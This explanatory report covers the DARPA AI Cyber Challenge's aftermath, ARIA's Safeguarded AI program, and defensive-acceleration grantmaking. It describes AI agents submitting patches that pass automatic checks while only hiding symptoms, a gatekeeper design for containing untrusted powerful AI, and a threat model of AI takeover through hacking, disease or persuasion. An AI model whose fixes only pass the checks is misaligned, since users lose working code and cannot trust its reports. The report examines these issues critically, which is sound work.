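DARPA required winners to outperform publicly available technology but ran no baseline systems in the contest. Zhang and colleagues later ran baselines on the same 63 flaws. To find flaws, they used fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs until one makes it fail. To repair them, they used MultiRetrieval, an AI patching agent from Team Atlanta's system, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. They ran each method three times and counted a flaw as solved if any run solved it.

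Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. MultiRetrieval correctly patched 31 and Claude Code 33, and together they patched 36. According to the study, a system that reliably applied just these methods would have placed in the top three.

The comparison favors the simpler agents, though the result is still striking for a contest meant to push the technology forward. The agents received an input that triggered each flaw, while the finalists had to find their own. The agents also did not have to share time and memory with dozens of other tasks. In addition, the organizers had deliberately made some flaws easy for fuzzers to find, so that those challenges would test patching and the sorting of duplicates. Many of these easy points came in the later phases, when several systems had already stalled.

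Together, the seven finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, roughly two-fifths of all they found, and repaired 16 that neither reference agent could, a little under two-fifths of all they repaired. But this compares the combined results of seven systems with those of one or two simpler tools.

Language models probably account for most of the extra discoveries. The team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain used only ordinary fuzzing and language models, and found several flaws that fuzzing alone did not. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges built around a proposed change to the code, where a model could read the change and work out what might go wrong. Models also helped when a program accepted only inputs in a strict format. A fuzzer that alters a PDF at random mostly produces files that the program rejects, while a model can read the parsing code and write a valid file that reaches the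 flaw.

The reference agents could patch nine flaws that no finalist repaired. One was in Wireshark. Team Atlanta's own agent could fix it in the laboratory, but during the contest the team allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and compiling Wireshark took most of that time.

The researchers who ran the baselines acknowledge that a longer fuzzing run or a different fuzzer might have found more. Nobody has put all seven systems on one platform and removed their techniques one at a time, which would be the best way to learn which techniques helped.

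### Whether the patches were right

A patch can stop a crash, compile and pass every test, and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had security experts read the patches that the two reference agents produced. Among the patches that passed the automatic checks, 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) were wrong.

Some patches only hid the symptom. An agent would often respond to an infinite loop by capping the number of repetitions, leaving the cause in place. Other patches changed what the program did. One flaw let a malicious archive write files outside the folder where the user unpacked it. The right fix was to check where each link in the archive pointed, but one patch rewrote the links, so harmless archives would also unpack differently.

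The best finalists seem to have done better. The study puts the error rate of the high-accuracy systems at 16–21%. These figures match their accuracy in the contest, where 83.8% of Team Atlanta's scored patches and 79.2% of Trail of Bits' were right. But DARPA's automatic tests could pass a patch that quietly changed a program's behavior, which is the kind of error that manual review caught in the reference agents' work. The comparison is therefore loose, and the finalists' true error rate may well be higher.

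Accuracy also varied widely between teams. All 11 of Shellphish's scored patches were correct, possibly because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting. Only 32% of the patches from Theori and 23% of those from All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

Georgia Tech (2026), where much of the study was done, said in announcing the study's presentation at a leading security conference that 38% to 46% of "AI-generated patches" were wrong. That range describes the two reference agents on these 63 flaws, and newer models do better. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of coding agents and models that were current in February 2026 on the same task. Researchers read all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45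 of the 63 flaws, and the weakest about 36. Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong.

The team then tried a simple remedy, giving another AI agent several patches for the same flaw and asking it to choose the best one. The chosen patches were usually as good as or better than those from the best single agent, and three candidates provided most of the benefit. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little.

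AI models do worse at patching harder flaws. In research that began in May 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex, high-impact flaws in real software. Few of either model's patches closed every known route to the flaw without changing anything else. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* concludes that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix them. Six flaws chosen for their difficulty are too few to support such a broad conclusion, especially as some of the tests gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. But the kinds of error were much the same as in the contest's software.

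For each of the 43 flaws DARPA counted as patched, the known triggers no longer worked and the program still passed its tests. A maintainer would have accepted fewer of these patches, but nobody measured how many.

### From contest code to usable tools

Four teams published their systems on the day of the award ceremony, and by September 2025 DARPA had reported that all seven were open source. Publication met the contest's most important condition but did not make the systems easy to use. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote in March that all seven were largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed. By the time they presented the work in August, they had softened the claim from all seven systems to "the majority".

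In response, the researchers built OSS-CRS, an open-source framework that runs cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer or in the cloud. It works on any project already set up for OSS-Fuzz, caps spending on models, and can combine several systems in one run. The researchers moved Team Atlanta's system onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Most of the researchers come from Georgia Tech, as do many of Team Atlanta's members, so the winners did much of the work of making the contest's results usable.

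The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, adopted the framework in April 2026. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) says the foundation will have people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers, because 20–40% of the patches are wrong. Maintainers have reason to want these checks. Chin and colleagues recount that the curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

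Several teams have since used their systems on real software. The following counts come from the teams or from OpenSSF.

| Team | Flaws found | Projects | Fixed by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, to February 2026 | 62 | 26 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 9 |

The number of flaws fixed is the more useful figure because it depends on maintainers' decisions and how much time they have. FuzzingBrain reports on its project page that maintainers of the printing system CUPS had fixed all six flaws reported to them, while maintainers of BlueZ, which handles Bluetooth on Linux, had fixed none of five.

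FuzzingBrain's later work also went beyond what the contest tested. DARPA had supplied the harnesses for the contest, but for real projects the team used language models to write new ones, which let it fuzz code that existing tests didn't reach. It ran each new harness for 20 hours or more. The team estimated that writing the harnesses by hand for 26 projects would have taken weeks.

### What happened to the real flaws

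The real flaws found in the contest took much longer to deal with than the planted ones. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges security reviews, and OSTIF hired the security firm Ada Logics to check each flaw before anyone contacted a maintainer. In *Hack to the Future*, OSTIF's account of the process, Woeste says the engineers reproduced all 27 candidate issues. This third count, after DARPA's 18 and the study's 25, covers everything the engineers could trigger, whether or not it turned out to matter for security.

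Some of the bugs found in the AI Cyber Challenge did not matter. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so they don't treat an input that causes such an error as a security flaw. The contest's scoring could not account for a project's own definition of a security problem.

Other flaws had already been removed or found before the reports arrived. Ordinary code changes had removed some, and OSS-Fuzz had found one that the project hadn't yet fixed. In other cases, Woeste thinks, projects received the teams' new harnesses before the checking was finished and used them to find and fix the same bugs. The contest deserves credit for those fixes but not for flaws that would have disappeared anyway. Woeste doesn't say how many flaws were in either group, so the number of real flaws that maintainers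 fixed because of the final is unknown.

### Money and adoption after the final

DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for finalists who used their systems on important real software, with up to $200,000 available to each team. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and followed how they worked with maintainers, a criterion the main contest had lacked. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, when this phase ended in March 2026. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per vulnerability, and left about 40% of the money unspent.

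DARPA ran the contest to protect critical infrastructure, but infrastructure operators have been slower to adopt the systems. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators. Others didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, thought their own staff were enough, or couldn't get permission. DARPA has introduced teams to operators and briefed industry councils, but it can't make a hospital or a water company change its procedures. Operators may still benefit indirectly, because their suppliers build products from the open-source packages that the teams have been repairing.

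The clearest success with infrastructure so far is Trail of Bits' work on medical devices with the US health department. That work differed greatly from the contest, whose final used source code. Device makers usually supply only the compiled program, which is much harder for language models to read, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system.

Theori has turned its contest system into a commercial product, Xint. In September 2026 it won further government work, according to the company press release *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026). The applications carry military communications.

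### After the general models of 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding flaws that the company held back its public release. Anthropic reported that engineers with no security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working attack the next morning. The challenge's finalists, by contrast, had spent two years building systems that only a few specialists could run.

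Such models may well have made the finalists' systems obsolete. In Team Atlanta's own tests, the best off-the-shelf coding agents of February 2026 correctly fixed about 45 of the contest's flaws, slightly more than all seven finalists had managed together, although the agents received the crashing input and the finalists didn't. Then in November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control over it. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw, less than half of what Team Atlanta spent per successful patch in the final. The comparison is rough because the flaws and the checks were different, but the Linux flaws were real ones in some of the world's most closely studied code.

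Zhang and colleagues reply that the new models and the contest's methods are complementary. Language models still produce false results and give different answers on different runs, so a system needs conventional tools to confirm their findings. Better models would also let designers simplify the rest of the system. OpenAI's pipeline gives this argument some support because, much like the finalists' systems, it has separate stages for finding flaws, confirming them, judging whether an attacker could exploit them, and writing patches.

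Experiments with specialized patching systems point to the same conclusion. *Prism* (2026), which divides the work among several teams of AI agents, fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge, beating the alternatives by 27 to 70 percentage points. *PatchIsland*, which grew out of Team Atlanta's patching agents, repaired 84 of 92 in its developers' internal tests. In both cases, the developers tested their own system on flaws from the contest, so the margins may be smaller on other software.

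The finalists also argue that their tools are cheaper than general models. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a general model without realizing it and get little useful information back. Brunson, whose company was a finalist, has an interest in the comparison. Running the contest systems also means paying for commercial models, as well as for cloud computing, which made up most of Team Atlanta's spending. A system that calls a model only where conventional tools fail can save money, but the savings shrink as models get cheaper.

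Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that people testing the new models on real systems still needed expertise to direct them and check their results. Aspen Digital, a policy program, argues that the limits are now checking reports, maintainers' time, and how fast organizations can install patches, and no longer finding flaws.

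On this evidence, general models have overtaken much of what the finalists built to find flaws, but the methods for confirming flaws and testing repairs are still useful. Some of the contest's code is still used for this. Team Atlanta has added general coding agents to OSS-CRS as components, along with the method for choosing among the agents' patches, so a maintainer can replace the model and keep the rest. But similar methods can also come from elsewhere, and the resemblance between OpenAI's pipeline and the finalists' systems is not evidence that OpenAI needed the contest to build it.

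## How ARIA chose, and then canceled, parts of Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program started in mid-2024 and aimed to build AI whose outputs carry mathematical guarantees of safety. In 2025 ARIA canceled the program's largest planned award, worth £18 million, because it by then expected much of the same technology to arrive soon without its funding.

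DARPA's finalists learned after their contest how far general-purpose models had caught up with their systems. ARIA faced the same problem before it had spent the £18 million.

### The director and the thesis

At ARIA, a program director decides both what to build and who gets the money. The director publishes a thesis arguing that a new capability is possible and worth having, then issues calls for proposals to develop it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives three conditions for any ARIA program: it should change what people think is possible or valuable, it could bring very large social and economic returns, and nobody is likely to achieve it without ARIA. Ammann gives no method for estimating this last, counterfactual condition.

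The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. Nora Ammann, who later wrote the revised thesis, was the program's technical specialist.

*Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's February call for software tools, explains how directors select projects. Staff first check that a proposal fits the call and look for national security risks and conflicts of interest. Expert reviewers from inside and outside ARIA then assess it against published criteria and advise the director, who makes the selection and has to justify it to colleagues. ARIA expects good proposals to be strong on some criteria and weak on others, and it considers how each would fit with the rest of the portfolio.

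Unlike DARPA in its small-business competition, ARIA doesn't weight its criteria. Its decisions depend much more on one person's judgment, so they are harder for outsiders to check and easier to reverse when circumstances change.

### What the program was meant to build

Suppose the operator of a power grid wants an AI system to decide which power stations run. The original plan would have worked roughly like this:

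1. Engineers, helped by AI assistants, write a mathematical model of the grid, including the things they are unsure about.
2. They state what must not happen. For example, the chance of a blackout over the next day must stay below a certain limit.
3. A very capable AI, locked inside a secure computing facility, trains a controller for the grid and produces a proof that the controller meets the limit.
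4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the operator uses the controller only if the proof is valid. If the safety checks later fail, a simpler backup controller takes over.

ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper. The operator doesn't have to trust the powerful AI, because the program that checks its proof is simple enough for people to inspect. But the proof still relies on the engineers' model of the grid being right. If they forgot that one storm can bring down two power lines at once, the power could still go out despite a valid proof.

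Dalrymple's program divided the work into three areas. The first was the mathematical toolkit, which included a language for writing such models, software to store them and check proofs, interfaces for working with them, and ways for the public to agree on how much risk is acceptable. The second was machine learning, which meant training AI systems to help write the models, draw consistent conclusions from them, prove that a plan is safe, and produce the controllers. The third was applications. ARIA's tender notice for this area, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), mentions energy systems, infectious disease, weather prediction, aircraft and robots as candidates. ARIA expected two to four groups to advance to a second phase with much more money.

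In its instructions for training controllers, ARIA wrote that it was mainly interested in harm "caused by the AI system itself", an unusual focus for a defensive program. The program would protect the grid operator mainly from a bad AI decision, and secondarily from criminals or foreign hackers. Ammann writes that the original thesis also aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

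### The £18 million award

ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning budget to one organization. In April 2025 it offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months planning such an organization. The main competition opened in June to those teams and anyone else, with an October 1 deadline. The winner would work from early 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA warned in the first call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), that it might fund nobody if no team gave it enough confidence.

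The June call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA, 2025), has four criteria:

- **Technical ability.** The team needed a credible research plan, a relevant record, and the ability to hire more top researchers.
- **Governance and security.** ARIA wanted a convincing legal structure, business model, board and security plan, along with outside funding.
- **Motivation.** Applicants had to show deep knowledge of the problem and a commitment to the program's mission.
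- **Benefit to the UK.** The work had to take place in Britain, or the team had to move there.

Applicants could use up to ten pages for the technical questions and up to forty for questions about their organization, including its board, staff and legal form. That balance is probably unusual for a research funder.

ARIA's reason was that the technology could be dual-use. It warned in the April call that the results, if the work succeeded, would carry "substantial misuse risks". ARIA gave no example, but an AI that models a power grid well enough to keep it stable might also help someone bring it down. The winner therefore needed security good enough to keep its models from leaking, and a process for deciding what to publish, license or share. Its board's sole mission would be to ensure that such decisions served humanity at large.

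ARIA did not let for-profit companies or universities host the work, explaining only that it didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. The application questions suggest a more specific concern about companies. Applicants had to explain how they would keep future profits from compromising the mission, and how they would prevent the loss of the technology through a restructuring or spin-off. Companies and universities could still take part by setting up a British nonprofit with its own board. ARIA cited the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research center, as an example of what universities might help create.

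Applicants also needed promises of outside money worth at least 20% of the award, or £3.6 million, which the backers would pay only if ARIA chose the team. The money would cover non-research running costs and add to the research budget. ARIA listed the requirement under a question about how the organization would support itself and become independent of ARIA after 2027. ARIA also got a second opinion, since another funder had to believe in the team. But the requirement made applying much more work and favored people who already knew wealthy donors.

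### A forecast in the application form

Two of the five technical questions were about what difference the research would make compared with what would happen without it. Applicants had to propose a measure of success for each part of the research and find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it. They then had to predict how their work would change each measure over two years, while "accounting for generic AI capabilities improvements (assuming no slowdown)".

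Suppose a hypothetical applicant measures how often an AI can write a valid safety proof for a set of test problems. General models currently succeed on 20% of them. The applicant predicts that by the end of 2027 general models will reach 60% without ARIA's help, and that its own will reach 75%. If both predictions held, the final report would show an improvement of 55 percentage points, but the award would have produced only 15 of them. If general models also reached 75%, the award would have contributed only any benefit from having the capability earlier, which is hard to quantify.

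ARIA's question went further than DARPA's rule that winners must beat the public tools available at the time, but it relied on applicants, who had a stake in the answer. An applicant who predicted very fast general progress would be arguing against their own grant. ARIA therefore needed its own forecast, and it eventually based its decision on that forecast.

### How ARIA stopped the competition

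Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on November 28. He said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected by that point. Results on tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a software task AI models can complete, had also exceeded his expectations. He was reacting to four or five successive models, not to one unusually good release.

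Dalrymple had concluded that he would probably choose no winner. The award was meant to pay a dedicated team to develop certain machine-learning capabilities, and he now expected many of those capabilities "to come online soon by default". It had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the competition so close to the deadline. When he mentioned his doubts to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him or her.

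A conventional research council would have found this hard. Dalrymple could change course with only his superiors' approval, and he praises ARIA for supporting directors who do so "before the picture is complete".

The same speed left others little to examine. The interview includes METR's results but not the predictions Dalrymple compared them with, so readers can't tell how large the surprise was. METR's tests also concern software work, so they are good evidence that AI would soon write better code but weaker evidence that it would build reliable mathematical models of a power grid or a drug trial.

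Several applicant teams had presumably spent the summer estimating how good general AI would be at these tasks by 2027, but Dalrymple does not mention consulting any of them. Although applicants had an incentive to be pessimistic about general models, a few independent estimates might have been a useful check on his own.

### Where the money went

ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical toolkit, which it would expand to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents working together. Dalrymple argued that better AI models make the toolkit more useful, because a good proof checker becomes more valuable when there are more proofs to check. A specialized proof-writing model loses its value once general models can write proofs. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the toolkit, since a proof has to cover every case and is therefore harder to fake than a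 program that passes a few tests.

The toolkit needed a demonstration, and Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between two points on the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, but many of those signals now cross the internet, where attackers can reach them. Such a firewall could protect old equipment without replacing it.

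DARPA's HACMS program had provided some evidence that this could work. In the 2010s it built formally verified software for real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood attacks by expert teams. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

A second cancellation followed in 2026, when ARIA announced on its main program page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it would drop the planned second phase for applications such as energy grids and concentrate on cybersecurity. First-phase projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. ARIA explained that AI progress had disproved one of the program's assumptions, that companies might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available. The gatekeeper was supposed to show that society could benefit from such AI without its open release. If companies release it anyway, a gatekeeper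 for power grids does little to reduce the danger.

Ammann adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would try to make society more resilient instead. By then she had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical advisor. The program's aim had changed in under two years from containing powerful AI to defending against people who use it.

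### The costs of canceling

The teams that had prepared bids lost the most. Up to five had received small grants for the work, but others had entered at their own expense. A full application required 30 to 50 pages, promises of £3.6 million, and ideally letters from researchers who had agreed to join. Some of this work may have been useful elsewhere, but a plan for a nonprofit usually isn't useful once its only large funder has withdrawn. ARIA had warned applicants that it might choose nobody, but they would reasonably have assumed that it would read their proposals first.

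The cancellation also left the program's toolkit without an important customer and its planned long-term owner. Under the original schedule, the winning organization would have approved the requirements for the toolkit's software in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of the code in 2027. In the revised thesis, Ammann lists maintenance after 2027 among the program's open questions.

A more basic objection is that the £18 million was meant to fund both a set of AI capabilities and an independent organization, with strong security and a public-interest board, to control them. General progress in AI might well supply the capabilities, but it wouldn't supply the organization, and faster progress at AI companies arguably makes such an organization more valuable. Dalrymple's interview deals almost entirely with the capabilities. The best reply is that careful control of one British model achieves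 little once companies sell equally capable ones, but ARIA implied this only months later, when it explained its second cancellation.

ARIA could also have hedged by giving the machine-learning winner a smaller first payment on terms like those of the toolkit contracts, which let ARIA end a project at a review after 12 months. But a new organization can't easily recruit a chief executive and leading researchers with a year's money. A single large award made sense for founding an institution, though it made it expensive for ARIA to wait and see how the work went.

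### Whether the expected capabilities arrived

Formal verification used to take a great deal of work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity projects cites seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, a rate of roughly 340 lines per person per year. The verified compiler CompCert needed about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years.

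General models could already do some of this work when ARIA canceled the award. The call cites *A benchmark for vericoding*, in which Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf language models formal descriptions of what a program should do. The models had to write both the program and a proof that it was correct. The benchmark contains 12,504 such descriptions in three groups of languages:

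| Language | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

The spread is wide, and a benchmark task is much smaller than an operating system. The results supported Dalrymple's forecast without settling it.

Later evidence is less direct. Ammann cites *MirrorCode*, a test that the research group Epoch AI published in April 2026. In it, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take human engineers 2–17 weeks. The result fits Dalrymple's view that general models were improving fast, but the test did not involve proving the software correct. Ammann also writes that the ability to verify software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it.

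This evidence makes Dalrymple's forecast plausible for software, but it is much less relevant to the rest of the award's purpose. Proofs about code are easier in one important way than proofs about a power grid, because code completely describes what a program does, while someone has to write the description of the grid and may get it wrong. How fast AI-assisted proof will spread from cybersecurity to other fields is still an open question for Ammann. ARIA has since dropped its planned second phase in those fields, so its own program may not settle the question.

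Canceling was probably the better choice. The most expensive part of the research would have competed directly with companies that have far more money, and the part that might have done better depended on a gatekeeper plan that ARIA soon abandoned for other reasons. The decision would be easier to defend if ARIA had published its forecasts and separately explained why it no longer wanted the institution.

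### The cybersecurity call

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA argues in the call that attackers currently have the advantage because a defender must protect every entrance, while an attacker needs only one. It attributes this to how people build software. ARIA writes that "there is nothing left for the attacker to find" if defenders can prove that a program does only what its designers intended.

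In the earlier scanner model, defenders find flaws one at a time and attackers exploit the ones defenders miss. A proof that rules out a whole class of flaws reduces the attacker's expected number of zero-days in that class to zero, even if attackers get better AI.

The result holds only for flaws that the proof covers. ARIA says this excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical leaks such as a chip's power use, and that the specification itself may be incomplete. It estimates that the remaining "pure cyber" category accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The trillion-pound figure deserves little weight because it rests on a 2019 estimate of the cost of cybercrime and a simple projection that the cost would keep doubling.

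ARIA planned to fund three to six defensive teams, called blue teams, at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one attacking red team at £2–3 million. The work runs in eight-week cycles. Blue teams build and verify a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and in the last week the blue teams study the results and agree on a new target with ARIA. The red team can watch the work throughout, so it starts its attack prepared, but it has only a week to attack several systems, far less time than a determined intruder would have.

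A suitable target protects many other systems, has a security property that someone can state precisely, and has a realistic route into use. One of ARIA's six examples is a verified version of the part of an SSH server that handles connections and logins. Administrators use SSH to control remote computers, and a bug in it can expose millions of machines. Another example, a system that decides which devices may connect to each other over a private network, comes close to Dalrymple's idea, though none of the six is a firewall.

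The table compares this call with ARIA's two from 2025.

| | Toolkit software (February 2025) | Machine learning (June 2025) | Cybersecurity (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £14.2 million for 3–6 teams | £18 million for one organization | £20 million for 3–6 blue teams and a red team |
| Comparison with the alternative | Must differ from work that others fund or develop | Forecast results, allowing for general AI progress | Must use AI to do what people alone could not |
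| Misuse | Identify major ethical, legal and regulatory risks | Governance and security are a main criterion | Identify major ethical, legal and regulatory risks |
| Publication | Open licenses | Applicant proposes a policy | Open specifications and proofs; teams own their software |
| Chance to change course | Review after 12 months | ARIA may fund nobody | New target every eight weeks |

As the second row shows, ARIA has a criterion called "Differentiated" in both the first and third calls, but changed its meaning. In 2025 it meant that nobody else was developing the same thing, while in 2026 it means that a team relies on AI to do work that would be too much for people. A project could meet the new criterion and still duplicate what an AI company will publish six months later. Applicants must describe earlier work on their target, but they no longer have to forecast what general models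 will do without their work.

The eight-week cycles partly make up for this. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article promoting the call, presents them as a way to keep adjusting the program's ambition to what has become possible. If a company verifies a widely used SSH server in the spring, ARIA's teams can switch to something else within weeks. Under the 2025 plan, ARIA would have committed to a research agenda for two years. The cycles require less foresight, but every eight weeks someone at ARIA still has to ask whether others would pursue the next target anyway.

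### Who received the money

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on mathematical theory lists 22 projects, 15 active and seven closed. Grouped by their titles, they look like this:

| Subject | Project leaders |
|---|---|
| Category theory and diagrams (9) | Zanasi; Corfield; Myers; Bonchi; Capucci; Master and Mihejevs; Staton; Sobocinski; Gambino |
| Programs that use chance or run in parallel (5) | Yoshida; Silva; Rajani and Orchard; Kavvos; Hadzihasanovic |
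| Proofs about AI agents and neural networks (4) | Abate; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Giacobbe; Gogioso |
| Other modeling and learning theory (4) | Kammar; Calinescu; Kosoy; Rosas |

University researchers lead 16 of the 22 projects, including three at Oxford. The heavy emphasis on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, follows from the program's thesis. Engineers describe physical systems, software and uncertainty in different mathematical languages, and Ammann calls it a "bet" that category theory can provide a common foundation for them. ARIA intends its directors to make such bets, but this one ties much of the theory budget to a single approach. If it fails, many of the projects will be less useful to the rest of the program.

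Six more teams study how the technology should fit into society, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on that area. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that obeys the law, and Markus Brill of the University of Warwick studies how to combine people's differing views about acceptable risk. Aviv Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation designs ways for the public to deliberate on AI specifications. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are developing better formal models of society, and Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations studies how to govern organizations that do advanced AI research. The sixth team, from Birmingham and the CISPA research center in Germany, wants to let outsiders verify that an AI system is safe without seeing private data.

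ARIA highlights one of the original applications, a project on supplying medicines led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients, and is now working with companies to test the results. ARIA canceled the planned second phase before projects like this could compete for it.

The cybersecurity call has produced eight funded projects so far. ARIA doesn't name the teams, but says the projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA first planned fewer than eight blue teams. Even at the lowest advertised prices, £20 million would cover only seven blue teams and the red team, so ARIA may have made smaller awards or found more money. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites further applications and reviews them every quarter,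 but may make no awards in a given round.

Until this call, most of the program's projects dealt with theory, tools and planning, and few would have protected a particular system from an attacker. The eight new projects are the first an outsider could judge by whether their software survives an attack. The first cycle was due to start on September 1, 2026, and the program page lists no red-team results yet. All the work is due to finish by the end of 2027.

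## How philanthropic funds for defensive acceleration choose grants

Vitalik Buterin coined the term "defensive acceleration" and has since given hundreds of millions of dollars to projects that fit it. Other funders close to the idea choose in quite different ways. Staff and technical advisers at the Foresight Institute read proposals. Entrepreneur First picks people before they have an idea. The Institute for Progress selects project ideas that nobody has yet agreed to carry out. In 2026, TheDAO Security Fund let nearly 4,000 donors decide how to divide about $1.4 million.

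### What Buterin wants to speed up

In *d/acc*, Buterin divides defense into physical, biological, cyber and information defense. He argues for the last three by asking how an AI might take over the world. It could break into computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust each other. He therefore wants better computer security, protection against disease and tools for judging information. The technologies he names include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, formal verification, prediction markets, and Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to misleading posts.

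Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. He also took seriously the fear that AI would lead to a totalitarian world government. That fear helps explain why he cares so much about who controls a defensive technology. He complains that the leading projects in vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and several other fields are proprietary, which he thinks damages public trust and turns attention to which team wins.

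The 2025 essay also added technologies that help people "thrive" to those that help them survive. Buterin argues that the same research often does both. For instance, cheap, portable imaging devices might help treat tiny blood clots and connect brains to computers. Even if he is right, the addition makes the idea less useful for turning down proposals, because most promising research will help somebody thrive.

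### What his own money went to

The largest sums have gone to protection against disease. Owocki reports that Buterin's two funds, Balvi and Kanro, have distributed more than $400 million for open-source biosecurity, pandemic prevention and better indoor air. Balvi's grantees include Varro, which makes sensors that detect airborne viruses and other pathogens, and OpenWater, which makes small medical imaging devices that use ultrasound.

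Varro is a very clear case of defensive technology, because a sensor that detects a virus in a room helps anyone who wants to avoid it and is of little use to someone trying to spread it. OpenWater's devices belong more to the "thrive" half of defensive acceleration.

Buterin made a much smaller gift of 256 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth less than $1 million at 2026 prices, to two private messaging projects, Session and SimpleX Chat. Many messaging apps already encrypt what people write. According to CryptoSlate's *Inside Vitalik's 256 ETH grants*, these two also try to hide the metadata, meaning who writes to whom, how often and over which networks.

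Session identifies each user by a pair of cryptographic keys instead of a phone number. It sends every message through several relays so no single relay can see both the sender and the recipient. SimpleX gives its users no permanent identifier. Two people connect through a one-time invitation or a QR code, and each conversation has its own keys, so the servers have no data that would reveal a user's contacts.

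Both apps protect a journalist's source from a government, but they also protect a gang from the police. A funder who trusts the police might decide the apps are not defensive on balance. Buterin doesn't assume that the authorities are good, so he can still consider a tool that works against them defensive, and the grant fits his philosophy well.

In January 2026 Buterin set aside another 16,384 ETH, then worth about $45 million, to spend over several years on open-source, secure and verifiable software and hardware. He mentioned finance, communication, governance, operating systems, secure hardware and biotechnology, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin ETH sales hit $35 million, exceeding planned 16,384 ETH allocation*. He has since sold slightly more ETH than he set aside, which is only the first step toward giving the money away.

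Outsiders can compare these gifts with his essays, and the gifts fit, but the essays are so broad that many other gifts would have fit too.

### The Foresight Institute's proposals and advisers

The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, runs a more conventional program. It gives away $4.5–5.5 million a year across four areas, which its *Secure AI Grant* lists as security technologies, AI tools for research and forecasting, safe interaction among many AI systems, and neurotechnology. Grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000. If they averaged $100,000, Foresight would make about 50 a year.

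For the security area, Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* describes three kinds of work:

- AI tools that find vulnerabilities or carry out practice attacks, especially on critical infrastructure
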